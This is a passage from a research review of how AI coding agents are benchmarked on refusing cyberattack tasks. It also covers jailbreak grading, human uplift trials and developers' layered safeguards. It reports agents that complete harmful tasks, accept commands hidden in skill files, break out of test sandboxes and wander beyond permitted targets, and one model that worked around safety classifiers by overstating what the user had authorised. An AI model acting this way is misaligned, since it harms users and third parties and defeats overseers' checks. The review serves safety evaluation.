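All nine models refused less and succeeded more when they could compile and revise their code. DeepSeek-Coder's success rate over all 160 prompts rose from 49.4% to 79.4%, which put it ahead of GPT-4o at 72.5%. But the models also saw the judge's scores and comments between attempts, so part of the gain may come from tailoring their code to the judge's scoring. Antivirus products flagged at most 5.6% of any model's programs. Most of the programs may have been harmless, or the products may not have recognised new code.

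The 2024 models are obsolete, but *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) ran RedCode on six newer ones. Without added defences, the agents refused 11.5% of the risky operations on average and achieved the harmful effect in 67.4%. They refused 32.5% of the malware prompts, ranging from 0% for Nemotron-Nano-9B to 78.8% for Qwen3-Coder-Next. Qwen3-Coder-Next is a specialised code model, so its result is more evidence against the idea that such models always refuse less.

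### Why RedCode and RMCBench seem to disagree

The agents tested in RedCode were less likely to reject a risky operation described in words than the same operation written as code. Chen and colleagues found the reverse in RMCBench.

In RedCode, the agent receives a finished program with an instruction to run it, so the dangerous command or file name is visible. When the tasks are given as written descriptions instead, the wording is mostly neutral, such as a request to write and run a script that fetches a web page, and the agent has to work out the dangerous part itself. In RMCBench, many of the written requests state a malicious purpose, and models refused those more often. For its code prompts, the model has to complete or translate a program, not run one.

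RedCode's results on malware prompts agree with RMCBench's. The prompts look like half-finished code, and most models seldom refused them even though the comments describe malicious behaviour. Guo and colleagues note that models trained for safety normally reject plain-language requests for malware, and suggest that safety training covers requests written as code less well.

Both benchmarks are therefore consistent with the idea that refusals depend on how visible the harm is and on whether the model has to run, write or finish the code. Whether the request is in words or code seems to matter less by itself. RedCode's evidence on this point is fairly narrow, because its detailed comparison of formats covers only GPT-4 in one type of agent. That agent also rejected Bash programs less often than Python programs, so the programming language can change the result too.

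### AgentHarm: separate scores for refusing and finishing

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) scores refusal and completion separately, because an agent can accept a harmful task and then fail at it. The benchmark has 110 openly malicious tasks in 11 categories, including cybercrime, expanded into 440 versions. Each task requires the agent to use several tools in the right order, such as a search followed by an email. The tools are simulated and return prepared results.

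The harm score gives points for each part of a task the agent completes, such as sending an email to the right address. An LLM judge handles only narrow questions, like whether the email is about the right subject. A second judge checks all of the agent's messages for a refusal, because some agents refuse only after using several tools.

| Model | Tasks refused | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | 1.1% | 82.2% |
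| GPT-4o mini | 22% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4o | 48.9% | 48.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 78.5% | 15.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.2% | 13.5% |

For these five models, the refusal rate was a good predictor of harm. Each model's refusal and completion rates add up to between 83% and 99%, so each model completed most of the tasks it didn't refuse. This is partly because the researchers chose fairly easy tasks. On harder tasks, models would differ more in what they could finish, and the refusal rate would predict harm less well.

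Each task also has a harmless counterpart on the same topic, which helps show why a harm score is low. With a jailbreak, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81.9% on the harmful tasks it didn't refuse, almost the same as the 82% it scored on the harmless ones. Its score of 13.5% without the jailbreak was therefore due to refusals, not to a lack of skill. GPT-3.5 Turbo had more trouble doing the tasks. It made up inputs and called tools at the same time when one needed the other's result. GPT-4o occasionally accepted a harmful task but wrote a respectful message instead of an abusive one.

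*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) used AgentHarm tasks to compare refusals in chat and with tools across eight open-weight models. Refusal rates fell in all eight, by 15.5 to 84.4 percentage points, when the models had tools and an instruction to act. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B refused nearly the same share of tasks in chat (94.1% and 93.5%), but with tools Llama refused 9.6% and Gemma 78.0%.

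Telling a model to behave like an agent, without giving it any tools, had little effect on refusals. Refusals fell in every model once tools were available, even when the instructions still asked for an answer in words. The researchers used an LLM judge to identify refusals in chat, but when models had tools, they looked for the tool calls that the harmful task required. A model that tried and failed to make the right call may therefore have been counted as refusing, in which case the true drop in refusals is larger.

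*Refused in Chat, Written in Code* (Kumar and Maple, 2026) found that refusals in chat did not predict what four commercial models would produce in a coding workflow.

### When should an agent refuse a hacking task?

Counting refusals is useful only if the agent should have refused. *A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents*, mainly from the AI security company Gray Swan, sorts targets into three groups. An agent should always refuse to attack "red" targets, which are government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems. It may always attack "green" targets, such as hacking puzzles and dummy servers on the user's own machine. All other targets are "yellow", and whether the agent should refuse to attack them depends on the context.

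The researchers want agents to inspect a target before deciding, because the address in a request can be misleading. They accept that an agent can't reliably verify whether the owner gave permission. Hospitals and power companies hire people to test their systems, and an agent that followed the red rule would refuse to help those people too. Most security work falls in the yellow group, and the researchers leave others to define its boundaries.

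The benchmark includes 20 web pages with known vulnerabilities. In the easy test, the agent sees a bare dummy page under the address of a real website, so a refusal counts as a false refusal. In the realistic test, the agent sees the real website, to which the researchers' own server adds a convincing vulnerable page. These sites all belong to the red group, so the agent should refuse. The table also includes the nine planning tasks described earlier. Its remaining figures show how often each model identified a site in the realistic test as real when questioned after its first look at it.

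| Model | Refused, easy test | Refused, realistic test | Identified the site as real | Refused, planning tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 62% | 82% | 13% |
| GPT-5.1 Codex | 100% | 21% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 0% | 74% | 0% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 99% | 5% or less | 73% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85% | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 0% | 61% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13% | 5% or less | 25% | 0% |
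| Nemotron Super 120B | 3% | 5% or less | 35% | 4% |

The paper's main finding, that six of the eight models almost never refused, comes from the realistic test. Four of those six had refused most of the requests in the easy test, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from refusing everything to refusing nothing. The realistic test's instructions presented the work as a legitimate assignment, which the models often cited afterwards as their reason for helping. The near-zero rates are therefore evidence that a plausible assignment can easily remove refusals, not that these models seldom refuse to attack websites.

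The agents' failure to recognise that the target is real explains only part of the problem. Claude Opus 4.5 identified the site as real 85% of the time and still never refused. GPT-5.2 refused in 62 of its 100 runs, but it inspected the site first in only 13 of those 62. In 18 of all 800 runs, the agent examined the target and then refused, which the researchers think is the right behaviour.

An agent that accepts a request may still be of little use. The researchers measured practical value by multiplying the share of easy requests a model accepted by the share of dummy pages it could exploit on a local server. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 74% and Nemotron Super 120B scored 2%, although both refused few easy requests. Nemotron often stopped early or produced tool calls that didn't work.

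### A harmless twin for every risky task

V3AST-Bench distinguishes models that avoid harm from models that can't do the work. It pairs each of its 212 risky software tasks with a harmless version that needs nearly the same steps. In one risky task, for example, the agent has to merge new code into a project while a required check is failing. In the harmless version, the checks pass. A model that can't merge code at all will do no harm in the risky task, but it will also fail the harmless version, which shows that it lacks the ability.

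Feng and colleagues ran every task four times for each combination of model and harness, the software that supplies the model's tools and instructions. They scored safety only on tasks where the agent completed the harmless version all four times. They counted a risky task as harmful if the agent caused the specified harm in any of its four runs, even if it later refused or apologised.

| Model | Harness | Harmless twins completed | Risky tasks with harm |
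|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 92.0% | 20.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Code | 92.0% | 52.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | Codex | 97.2% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex | 97.2% | 63.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | Mini-SWE-agent | 96.2% | 28.4% |
| GLM-5.3 | Codex | 96.2% | 77.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Claude Code | 51.9% | 95.5% |

The first six rows are pairs with equal ability on the harmless tasks, but the rate of harm differs by at least 30 percentage points in each pair, so skill at the work doesn't determine how safe an agent is. The stronger models also caused less harm than the tiny Qwen3.5-4B, but that model's rate is high partly because the researchers had adjusted the tasks until it would usually cause harm.

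The two GLM-5.3 rows show the same model in different harnesses. Feng and colleagues note that Codex tells the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. In one Codex run, Kimi-K3 recognised that a change would expose customers' data and considered stopping, but decided that its instructions to work autonomously ruled that out and published the change. In another run with the same instructions, it stopped. Such instructions may explain some failures, but for most models the difference between Codex and Mini-SWE-agent was under five points, so GLM-5.3 is an exception.

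The rates would be lower for a single run. If Claude Opus 4.8 caused harm in 20.9% of tasks over four attempts, its average rate per attempt was between 5.2% and 20.9%. In some of the benchmark's tasks the user asks for the harmful action, and in others the danger comes from a file or web page that the agent reads while working for an honest user. Ten of the eleven models caused harm more often in the second kind of task.

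### Harmless outcomes that weren't refusals

An agent may cause no harm because it refuses, finds a safe way to finish, misses the harmful instruction, makes a mistake or runs out of time. The reason matters because some are unlikely to last. A better model may avoid the mistake, and an agent with more time may finish the attack.

Wu and colleagues added security rules to the agents' standing instructions, including an order to refuse harmful requests outright. With one version of the rules, GPT-oss-120B refused 0.1% of the risky RedCode operations, down from 9.2% without the rules. It achieved the harmful effect in only 7.4% of the operations, and tried and failed in the other 92.5%. Someone who looked only at refusals would conclude that the rules had made the model less safe.

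The harm rate alone also can't show that the defence worked as intended. The researchers found that the rules rarely made agents refuse harmless programming tasks, but they didn't check whether the agents could still finish those tasks. If GPT-oss-120B also began to fail at ordinary work, the defence may have damaged its abilities more than it improved its judgement. Testing agents on harmless twins like those in V3AST-Bench could settle this.

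*Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) looked more closely at why agents do no harm. A skill is a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent loads to learn a particular job, and developers often download skills that strangers wrote. The researchers hid 471 known attack commands in such files and tested two coding agents, Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. In every test, the user made only an innocent request to build a simple web app.

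In 5,629 completed runs, Gemini CLI accepted the hidden command about 96% of the time and Qwen Code about 74%. The agent didn't accept it in the other 843 runs.

| What the agent did in the 843 runs | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Never mentioned the hidden step | 421 | 50% |
| Mentioned it without agreeing or refusing | 236 | 28% |
| Recognised it as unsafe and refused | 112 | 13% |
| Skipped it as irrelevant to the web app | 74 | 9% |

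The 112 refusals make up 1.99% of all runs. Counting every run without an accepted command as a refusal would have given a rate of 15%, more than seven times the actual rate. Qwen Code was the safer agent, but it refused in only 95 of the 732 runs in which it didn't accept the command. It skipped the step as irrelevant in another 74, which Gemini CLI never did.

These figures rely more on what the agents said than those from the other tests in this section. A run counted as accepting the command if the agent said it would run it, and the researchers confirmed that a command had actually run in only one case. They attribute the lack of confirmation to the two-minute time limit and the restricted environment. With more time, some agents might have carried out the attack, and others might have ended up refusing.

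The labels are also less certain for Qwen Code. The three LLM judges agreed on its runs no more often than chance, and they put its acceptance rate at 22%, 72% and 95%. A person who labelled a sample of the disputed runs without seeing the judges' votes mostly agreed with the majority, which makes the overall figure more believable. Only one person sorted most of the 843 runs by reason, so nobody knows how often a second person would have chosen differently.

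### Artificial targets and agents that suspect a test

Artificial targets can make agents look safer or more dangerous than they are. In RedCode, some of the dangerous websites had words such as "malicious" in their addresses, and the GPT-4 agent rejected many requests to visit them. Agents rejected fewer when the researchers replaced the addresses with random characters. AgentHarm's imitation tools return prepared results, which makes a harmful task easier to finish than it would be in real life. The Gray Swan tests used real websites, but the most valuable targets are often internal systems that outside researchers can't reach.

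More realistic tests carry risks of their own. Feng and colleagues report that in July 2026, agents in OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests broke out of their isolated environment and ran unauthorised code on the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Feng and colleagues ran their own tests in sealed containers, but they turned off the permission checks that Claude Code and Codex normally offer, so the rates of harm they measured may overstate those for a product with the checks on.

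An agent may also behave differently if it suspects a test. Feng and colleagues suggest that this could bias results in either direction, because an agent that expects a test of skill may ignore risks to finish the job, while one that expects a safety test may refuse too much. The Gray Swan results show some sign of the first effect. After finding a vulnerability, the Gemini models went on to look for a "flag", the hidden text a player finds to win a hacking puzzle, even on what appeared to be a live website. Gemini 3.1 Pro also identified only a quarter of the realistic sites as real, so it may have complied partly because it thought it was playing a game. This explanation fits Claude Opus 4.5 much less well.

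Results for older models can go out of date within months. In Claude Code, the share of V3AST-Bench tasks with harm fell from 52.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, to 20.9% for Opus 4.8, released in May. OpenAI's models showed a much smaller drop in Codex, from 70.4% for GPT-5.5 to 63.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The refusal rates for GPT-5.2 and the Claude 4.5 models may therefore not reliably predict how their successors behave, and the 2024 results for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are mainly of historical interest.

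## Measurements of how useful the help is to an attacker

An agent that exploits a dummy web page may have done something an attacker could already do in an afternoon with a search engine. To measure how much a model helps an attacker, researchers can grade its answers, compare people who have the model with people who don't, or compare the model with the tools attackers already have.

### Grading the answer

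Many early papers on jailbreaks reported success rates near 100%, often because they counted any response that wasn't an explicit refusal as a success. In *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024) repeated one jailbreak with a reported success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and found that the answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 harmful requests of many kinds. An LLM judge scores each response:

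score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

Here "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates the response from 1 to 5 for specificity and again for convincingness, and the researchers rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 3 for specificity and 5 for convincingness scores (0.5 + 1) / 2, or 0.75, while a vague, unconvincing answer scores 0, the same as a refusal.

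Five people then rated 1,361 responses on the same scale. Searching the responses for refusal phrases overestimated the human score by 0.48 on average, compared with 0.01 for the StrongREJECT judge. The phrase search also ranked the jailbreaks badly: its ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking.

Souly and colleagues suspected that jailbreaks make models less capable. They tested this on Dolphin, a model fine-tuned to undo its safety training, so that refusals couldn't affect the result. The jailbreaks that got the most answers from safety-trained models tended to get worse answers from Dolphin. They also tended to lower GPT-4o's score on harmless exam questions.

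Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss on questions with known answers. They made models refuse maths and biology questions, got past the refusals and counted the correct answers:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

The second accuracy covers only the questions the model answered. A fall from 90% to 45% is a tax of 50%. The highest tax they found was 92%.

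Jailbreaking seems to reduce performance less as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports an average performance loss of 33.1% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 7.7% for Claude Opus 4.6 at its highest reasoning setting. These figures are for biology questions, and a preliminary test on an agent task showed a loss of about 40%. The 2024 finding that jailbroken answers are usually poor may no longer hold for chat, but it is too early to tell for code agents.

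StrongREJECT's ratings don't suit code very well, because a program can look specific and convincing and still crash. The version of the rubric reproduced in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) also requires the judge to choose the higher score when unsure, which would favour plausible programs that don't work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) uses a scale made for malicious code, where 1 means irrelevant code, 5 a partial program and 10 a complete one. But for the top scores, the judge has to guess whether antivirus companies would flag the program, and real antivirus products seldom flagged programs in the RedCode tests.

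Running the code avoids some of this guesswork. *Breaking the Code* (2025), the JAWS-Bench paper, checks that a program has no syntax errors, then runs it in a container. An automated judge decides whether each program ran, and it was right on all 50 examples the researchers checked by hand. A working keylogger might still fail this test because it is supposed to keep running.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025), in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, wrote 100 neutrally worded technical questions that an attacker might ask during an operation. They checked each response either by looking for expected phrases or by running the script it contained. For comparison, they also sent the models 40 openly malicious requests from HarmBench, a general safety benchmark.

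| Model | Openly malicious requests answered | Neutral questions answered | Neutral questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8% | 93% | 55% |
| GPT-4 | 13% | 99% | 52% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 34% | 90% | 33% |

Gemini 1.5 Pro was the most willing to answer openly malicious requests, but it gave the fewest correct answers to the neutral questions. Ranking these models by refusal rate would therefore have misjudged which were most useful to an attacker who knew to phrase requests neutrally. The phrase matching probably marked some valid answers as wrong, so the true accuracy may be somewhat higher.

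### Trials with people

A correct answer is useful only if the recipient can act on it. Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than without it. Researchers measure it by giving the same kind of task to one group with a model and another without.

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) reports an early trial with 62 volunteers from Meta. Half were experts in offensive security, and the rest had technical jobs but no such expertise. Each person spent an hour on a simulated attack without a language model, then used Llama 3 405B for an hour on a different attack of similar difficulty. Each attack had four phases: exploring the network, finding a vulnerability, exploiting it and gaining more control over the machine.

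With Llama 3, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer. Neither difference was statistically significant, and no novice finished every phase of either attack. Wan and colleagues concluded that the model gave no significant uplift over search engines.

This is weak evidence that the model was useless, because results varied so much between people that the trial could detect only a large effect. Everyone also did the stage without the model before the stage with it. They may have done better in the second stage because they had practised, or worse because they were running late for meetings.

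*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes a better-designed trial that RAND, a research organisation, ran for the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) between September 2025 and January 2026. The researchers randomly gave half of the 157 participants access to AI models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants attempted three attack chains, each a series of linked steps.

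The uplift for finishing a whole chain was mostly not significant. On the easiest chain, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points for novices and 5 points for people with technical skills. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. Novices gained most on the first questions, which suggests that the models helped them more with getting started than with carrying out the attack.

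Half of the participants with AI access met refusals, and 40% of those, or about a fifth of all participants with AI access, needed three or more follow-ups to get an answer. Aguirre and colleagues say this made participants less efficient, so the uplift might be higher than measured if the models did not refuse.

These results were outdated almost immediately. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) gave the same challenges to Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. The agents solved each challenge in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The researchers put no meaningful cyber knowledge in their prompts and stepped in only when a process hung.

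No novices took part in this second test, so it doesn't measure uplift directly. But if the agent can finish a challenge almost alone, the user's skill can't matter much. One model used progress that another model had already made on a target, so some of the attacks may have been easier than they should have been.

The newest trial, *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), compared people working with and without an agent. It matched 40 participants into pairs, mainly by their experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). One person in each pair, chosen at random, could use Claude Code running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Everyone had eight hours to attack the same simulated company network, and experts scored the severity of each confirmed finding from 1 to 8.

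| Result | With the agent | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Average number of findings | 15.3 | 5.6 |
| Participants with a finding on the internal network | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Participants who went outside the permitted targets | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs, though the highest individual score, 158, came from someone without it. This trial provides much stronger evidence of uplift than either earlier one. The participants were authorised testers, but a criminal with similar skills could presumably gain as much, and wouldn't care about staying within the permitted targets.

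Several things could explain why this trial found a large effect and RAND's didn't. Participants in this trial had an agent that could run commands, whereas RAND's had chatbots. This trial also gave points for partial progress, and Yu and colleagues chose their model partly because it supported authorised testing without frequent safety interruptions.

Yu and colleagues also ran the agent once on its own. It scored 76, above the average for people who had its help, but never reached the internal network. They take this as a sign that people and agents achieve more together. One run is weak evidence for that, since 7 of the 20 people with the agent didn't reach the internal network either.

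It is also unclear who gains most. RAND's estimates were higher for novices, but IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) describes a hacking competition in which AI helped experienced teams more. The randomised trial is better evidence because competing teams differ in more than their use of AI, though the difference it found may be due to chance.

### What an attacker could use instead

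If an attacker could get the same help elsewhere, a model that answers adds little and a model that refuses prevents little. The relevant quantity is

added help = (chance of success with the model) − (chance of success with the best alternative)

In 2024, an attacker's best alternative to a model was often ordinary software. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 was no better than traditional tools at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities in a set of test challenges. Whatever its refusal rate, Llama 3 therefore gave almost no extra help on these tasks to someone who already had those tools.

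The main alternative to a leading closed model is now an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's classifiers or monitoring. In mid-2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared open-weight models with closed ones. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on 70 short security tasks and about as well as Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. This put it four to seven months behind the closed models, compared with six to ten months for open models in 2025.

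Refusals barely slowed the testers. The open models were also cheaper. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model didn't get as far. Opus 4.6 was one of the models that solved RAND's challenges, so GLM-5.2 could probably solve many of them too.

A closed model's refusals should therefore matter most for tasks that open models can't yet do. That set could grow or shrink. In April 2026, AISI found some of the largest jumps in cyber ability it has measured, in the closed models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and it doesn't assume that open models will match them as quickly. Developers also have a stake in this comparison. Anthropic, for example, argued in June 2026 that a bypass of Claude Fable 5's safeguards gave users nothing unique.

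### Combinations of safe models

An attacker can use more than one model, which comparisons between individual models don't account for. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2024) tested combining a weak model that rarely refuses with a strong model that usually refuses. Claude 3 Opus wrote 130 tasks that each called for a malicious Python script, and GPT-4 judged whether the resulting scripts would work. The strong model received only harmless programming tasks, and the weak model wrote the final script.

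| Models used | Refused to write the malicious script | Scripts judged to work |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B alone | 0% | 2.3% |
| Mixtral 8x7B alone | 0.8% | 10.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku alone | 85.4% | 3.8% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet alone | 100% | 0% |
| Claude 3 Opus alone | 98.5% | 1.5% |
| Mistral 7B with Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 5.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B with Claude 3 Opus | 0% | 21.5% |

Working alone, Mixtral almost never refused, but about nine in ten of its scripts failed. Opus almost always refused when asked directly. Together they produced 28 working scripts, twice as many as the 14 Mixtral produced alone. When Mixtral also did Opus's part of the work, its success rate was only 8.5%, so the improvement came from Opus's help and not from the extra steps.

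Tested separately, Mixtral would have seemed fairly safe because it was incompetent, and Opus very safe because it refused. Neither result predicts what the two can do together. Opus's refusal training worked as intended, and training it to refuse malicious requests more often wouldn't have helped, because it never received one. This is the problem of harmful programs made of harmless parts, and it is harder here because no single developer sees all the requests.

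Jones and colleagues conclude that developers should test models in combination, and keep testing after release because each new model can be combined with existing ones. A developer could test a strong model by measuring how much it improves the results of the best freely available weak one. This would measure help that the strong model's refusal rate doesn't capture.

The experiment is limited because nobody ran the scripts, the researchers counted any response that didn't begin like a Python script as a refusal, and the models are now obsolete. Success generally rose with the quality of both models, so Jones and colleagues expected the danger to grow. But as open models catch up, attackers have less need for a second model, and combining models may matter mainly for the hardest tasks.

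### Why capability isn't the same as risk

Even a model that adds a lot of help may cause little harm if attackers don't use it. Lukošiūtė and Swanda, who worked at Cisco, argued in early 2025 that security benchmarks are much less informative about risk than their creators suggest. A standard risk assessment identifies a hazard and estimates how often it will occur and how serious the consequences will be. A benchmark identifies the hazard and gives some information about frequency, since attackers are unlikely to rely on a model that keeps failing.

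The rest of the frequency estimate depends on whether attackers have a reason to adopt the model. It might save them money, let them attack more victims at once, reduce the expertise they need or help them avoid detection. The consequences depend on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, in which attackers send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. By 2023 language models could write fluent phishing emails, but the FBI's complaint centre recorded no notable increase in phishing reports that year. A separate count of phishing fell sharply when a provider of free web addresses shut down. They infer that writing the emails probably wasn't what limited the attackers.

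The researchers applied the same reasoning to their own test, in which the models answered over 90% of the neutral questions and got about half right. They rated the risk as moderate because the help sped up known techniques but didn't let a complete novice carry out an attack from start to finish.

The general argument still holds, but that rating is out of date. RAND's second test suggests that a novice who can install Claude Code can now complete attacks that nearly everyone in the first trial failed to complete. The low cost also makes it easier to attack many targets. Lukošiūtė and Swanda had said that a much more accurate open-weight model would worry them, and GLM-5.2 comes close to that description. Attackers can also get further by spending more on computing power. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August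 2024 and February 2026, and their performance kept rising as they used more of it, with no sign of a plateau.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda considered the objection that broad capability testing is useful as an early warning because nobody can predict which abilities attackers will adopt. They replied that researchers have limited time and need to set priorities. The objection looks stronger now, because their assumptions about novices failed in little more than a year, and a capability test revealed the failure.

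Such tests still can't show how often attackers succeed against real organisations, which researchers can only learn from records of actual attacks. Nobody was defending the targets in the RAND and AISI tests, so an agent didn't need to avoid detection. Sperisen and colleagues want future tests to include people who try to detect and stop the attack, though such tests would cost more and their results would depend on the defenders' skill. The current tests also don't measure how much the same models help defenders.

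## Developers' tests of the safeguards on deployed models

When paying customers use a leading model, several other systems can intervene before an answer reaches them. Developers test these safeguards before release and publish some of the results in a system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic's Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is open to everyone and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos has looser safeguards, and only vetted users can get direct access to it. Any difference between their scores on the same test must therefore come from the safeguards or chance.

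### How a request passes through the layers

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, describes two stages of screening for cyber requests. First, a probe reads the model's internal activations and flags any traffic that looks related to cybersecurity. A language model trained as a classifier then examines the flagged conversations, and the two results together determine whether to block.

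The classifier checks only the requests that the probe flags, so it can't catch any that the probe misses. As a hypothetical example, if the probe caught 99% of harmful requests and the classifier caught 95% of those, the pair would catch about 94% (0.99 × 0.95). Anthropic trained the classifier on harmful exchanges, variations that imitate jailbreaks, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave more weight to long agent sessions, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

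When the system blocks a cyber request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead on most interfaces. If the system lets the request through, Fable 5.1 can still refuse it. Anthropic also looks for misuse afterward. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that everyone who used Fable 5 had to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days.

The remaining layer restricts access according to who the user is. In June, Anthropic released Mythos 5 to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). By November, organisations could apply for Mythos through the Cyber Verification Program (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Enterprise customers outside the programme can use Claude Security, which runs on Mythos, to find vulnerabilities in their code and get suggested patches,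 but they cannot ask it for an exploit.

Vetting gives Anthropic information about the user that the request leaves out. Vetting matters more if the model is easy to persuade, and Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5 did. During internal use, Anthropic also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. It was apparently trying to finish the user's task.

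OpenAI also combines several layers of safeguards. They blocked 29 of the direct security questions that Yang and colleagues sent to two GPT-5.6 models. In August 2026, OpenAI launched a two-tier access programme for security work alongside a model, GPT 5.6 Cyber. *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* (Maundrill, 2026) describes a new monitoring system in which classifiers pass suspicious activity to automated investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and use of tools. OpenAI built the system mainly to monitor its own models during development, and OpenAI aims for it to raise an alert within 30 minutes. A developer could close a customer's account after such an alert, but couldn't take back code the customer already had.

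### What the model refuses without the classifiers

Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 as a Claude Code agent with the additional safeguards off. The test used 61 malicious prompts, such as requests for malware, and 61 dual-use or benign prompts, such as requests to test a website for vulnerabilities. Anthropic ran each prompt ten times.

| Model, without added safeguards | Malicious requests refused | Dual-use and benign requests assisted |
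|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 90.3% | 98.4% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 90.7% | 99.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 90.7% | 96.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 83.6% | 99.7% |

In about one in ten malicious runs, Mythos 5.1 did not refuse. This figure does not show whether the resulting code worked or how many of the same requests the classifiers would have blocked.

The small number of prompts also makes the results imprecise. The 95% margin of error on the 90.3% is about 2 percentage points if the ten runs of each prompt were independent, and about 7 points if all ten always had the same outcome. The top three refusal rates are therefore indistinguishable. Opus 5 may really be more willing to help with malicious coding, but in a test of 112 harmful computer-use tasks it refused the largest share of the four models, 93.75%, compared with 85.71% for Mythos 5.1.

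Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious Claude Code requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. Mythos 5 refused malicious requests at the same rate as Sonnet 5 in the table and helped with slightly more legitimate ones, so a model may be able to refuse as many malicious requests with fewer false refusals. However, the difference in legitimate requests is 13 runs out of 610, which could come from just two prompts.

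Standing instructions can change a model's refusal rate without retraining. In Anthropic's tests on many kinds of harmful requests, adding the instructions it uses on claude.ai, its chat website, raised the share of responses that gave no harmful help from 94.67% to 99.53%. False refusals rose from 0% to 0.34%. Without the instructions, the model did worse than Opus 5, mostly on questions about illegal drugs, so the effect on code requests may be quite different.

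### What the classifiers catch and what they block by mistake

Fable 5.1's classifiers reached the ceiling on Anthropic's test of prohibited and high-risk dual-use requests. This is a good result, but it means the test is now too easy to reveal the remaining weaknesses.

For a separate test on finding vulnerabilities, Anthropic sampled real traffic that its monitoring probes had picked out, then had a language model grade it. The test therefore excluded any harmful requests the monitoring probes missed. If the safeguard's own probe tends to miss the same requests, the test will overestimate how many harmful requests the safeguard catches.

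Whether a block counts as a mistake depends on the developer's policy, which can change between releases. Fable 5.1 lets everyone look for vulnerabilities in source code, the version of a program that people write and read. It still blocks searching for them in compiled binaries, the version that a computer runs, because attackers often don't have the source code. But when Anthropic described Fable 5's safeguards, it listed taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. Malware analysts usually have only the binary, so the classifier has to distinguish their work from the very similar work of searching binaries for vulnerabilities, which it should block.

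Anthropic also tested the classifiers on security sessions that a language model had judged purely defensive. Fable 5.1 blocked significantly fewer of them than Fable 5, though more than Opus 5 or Sonnet 5. In *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, the blogger paddo (2026) cites Anthropic's figure of 60% fewer false positives (unintended blocks) from the cyber safeguards.

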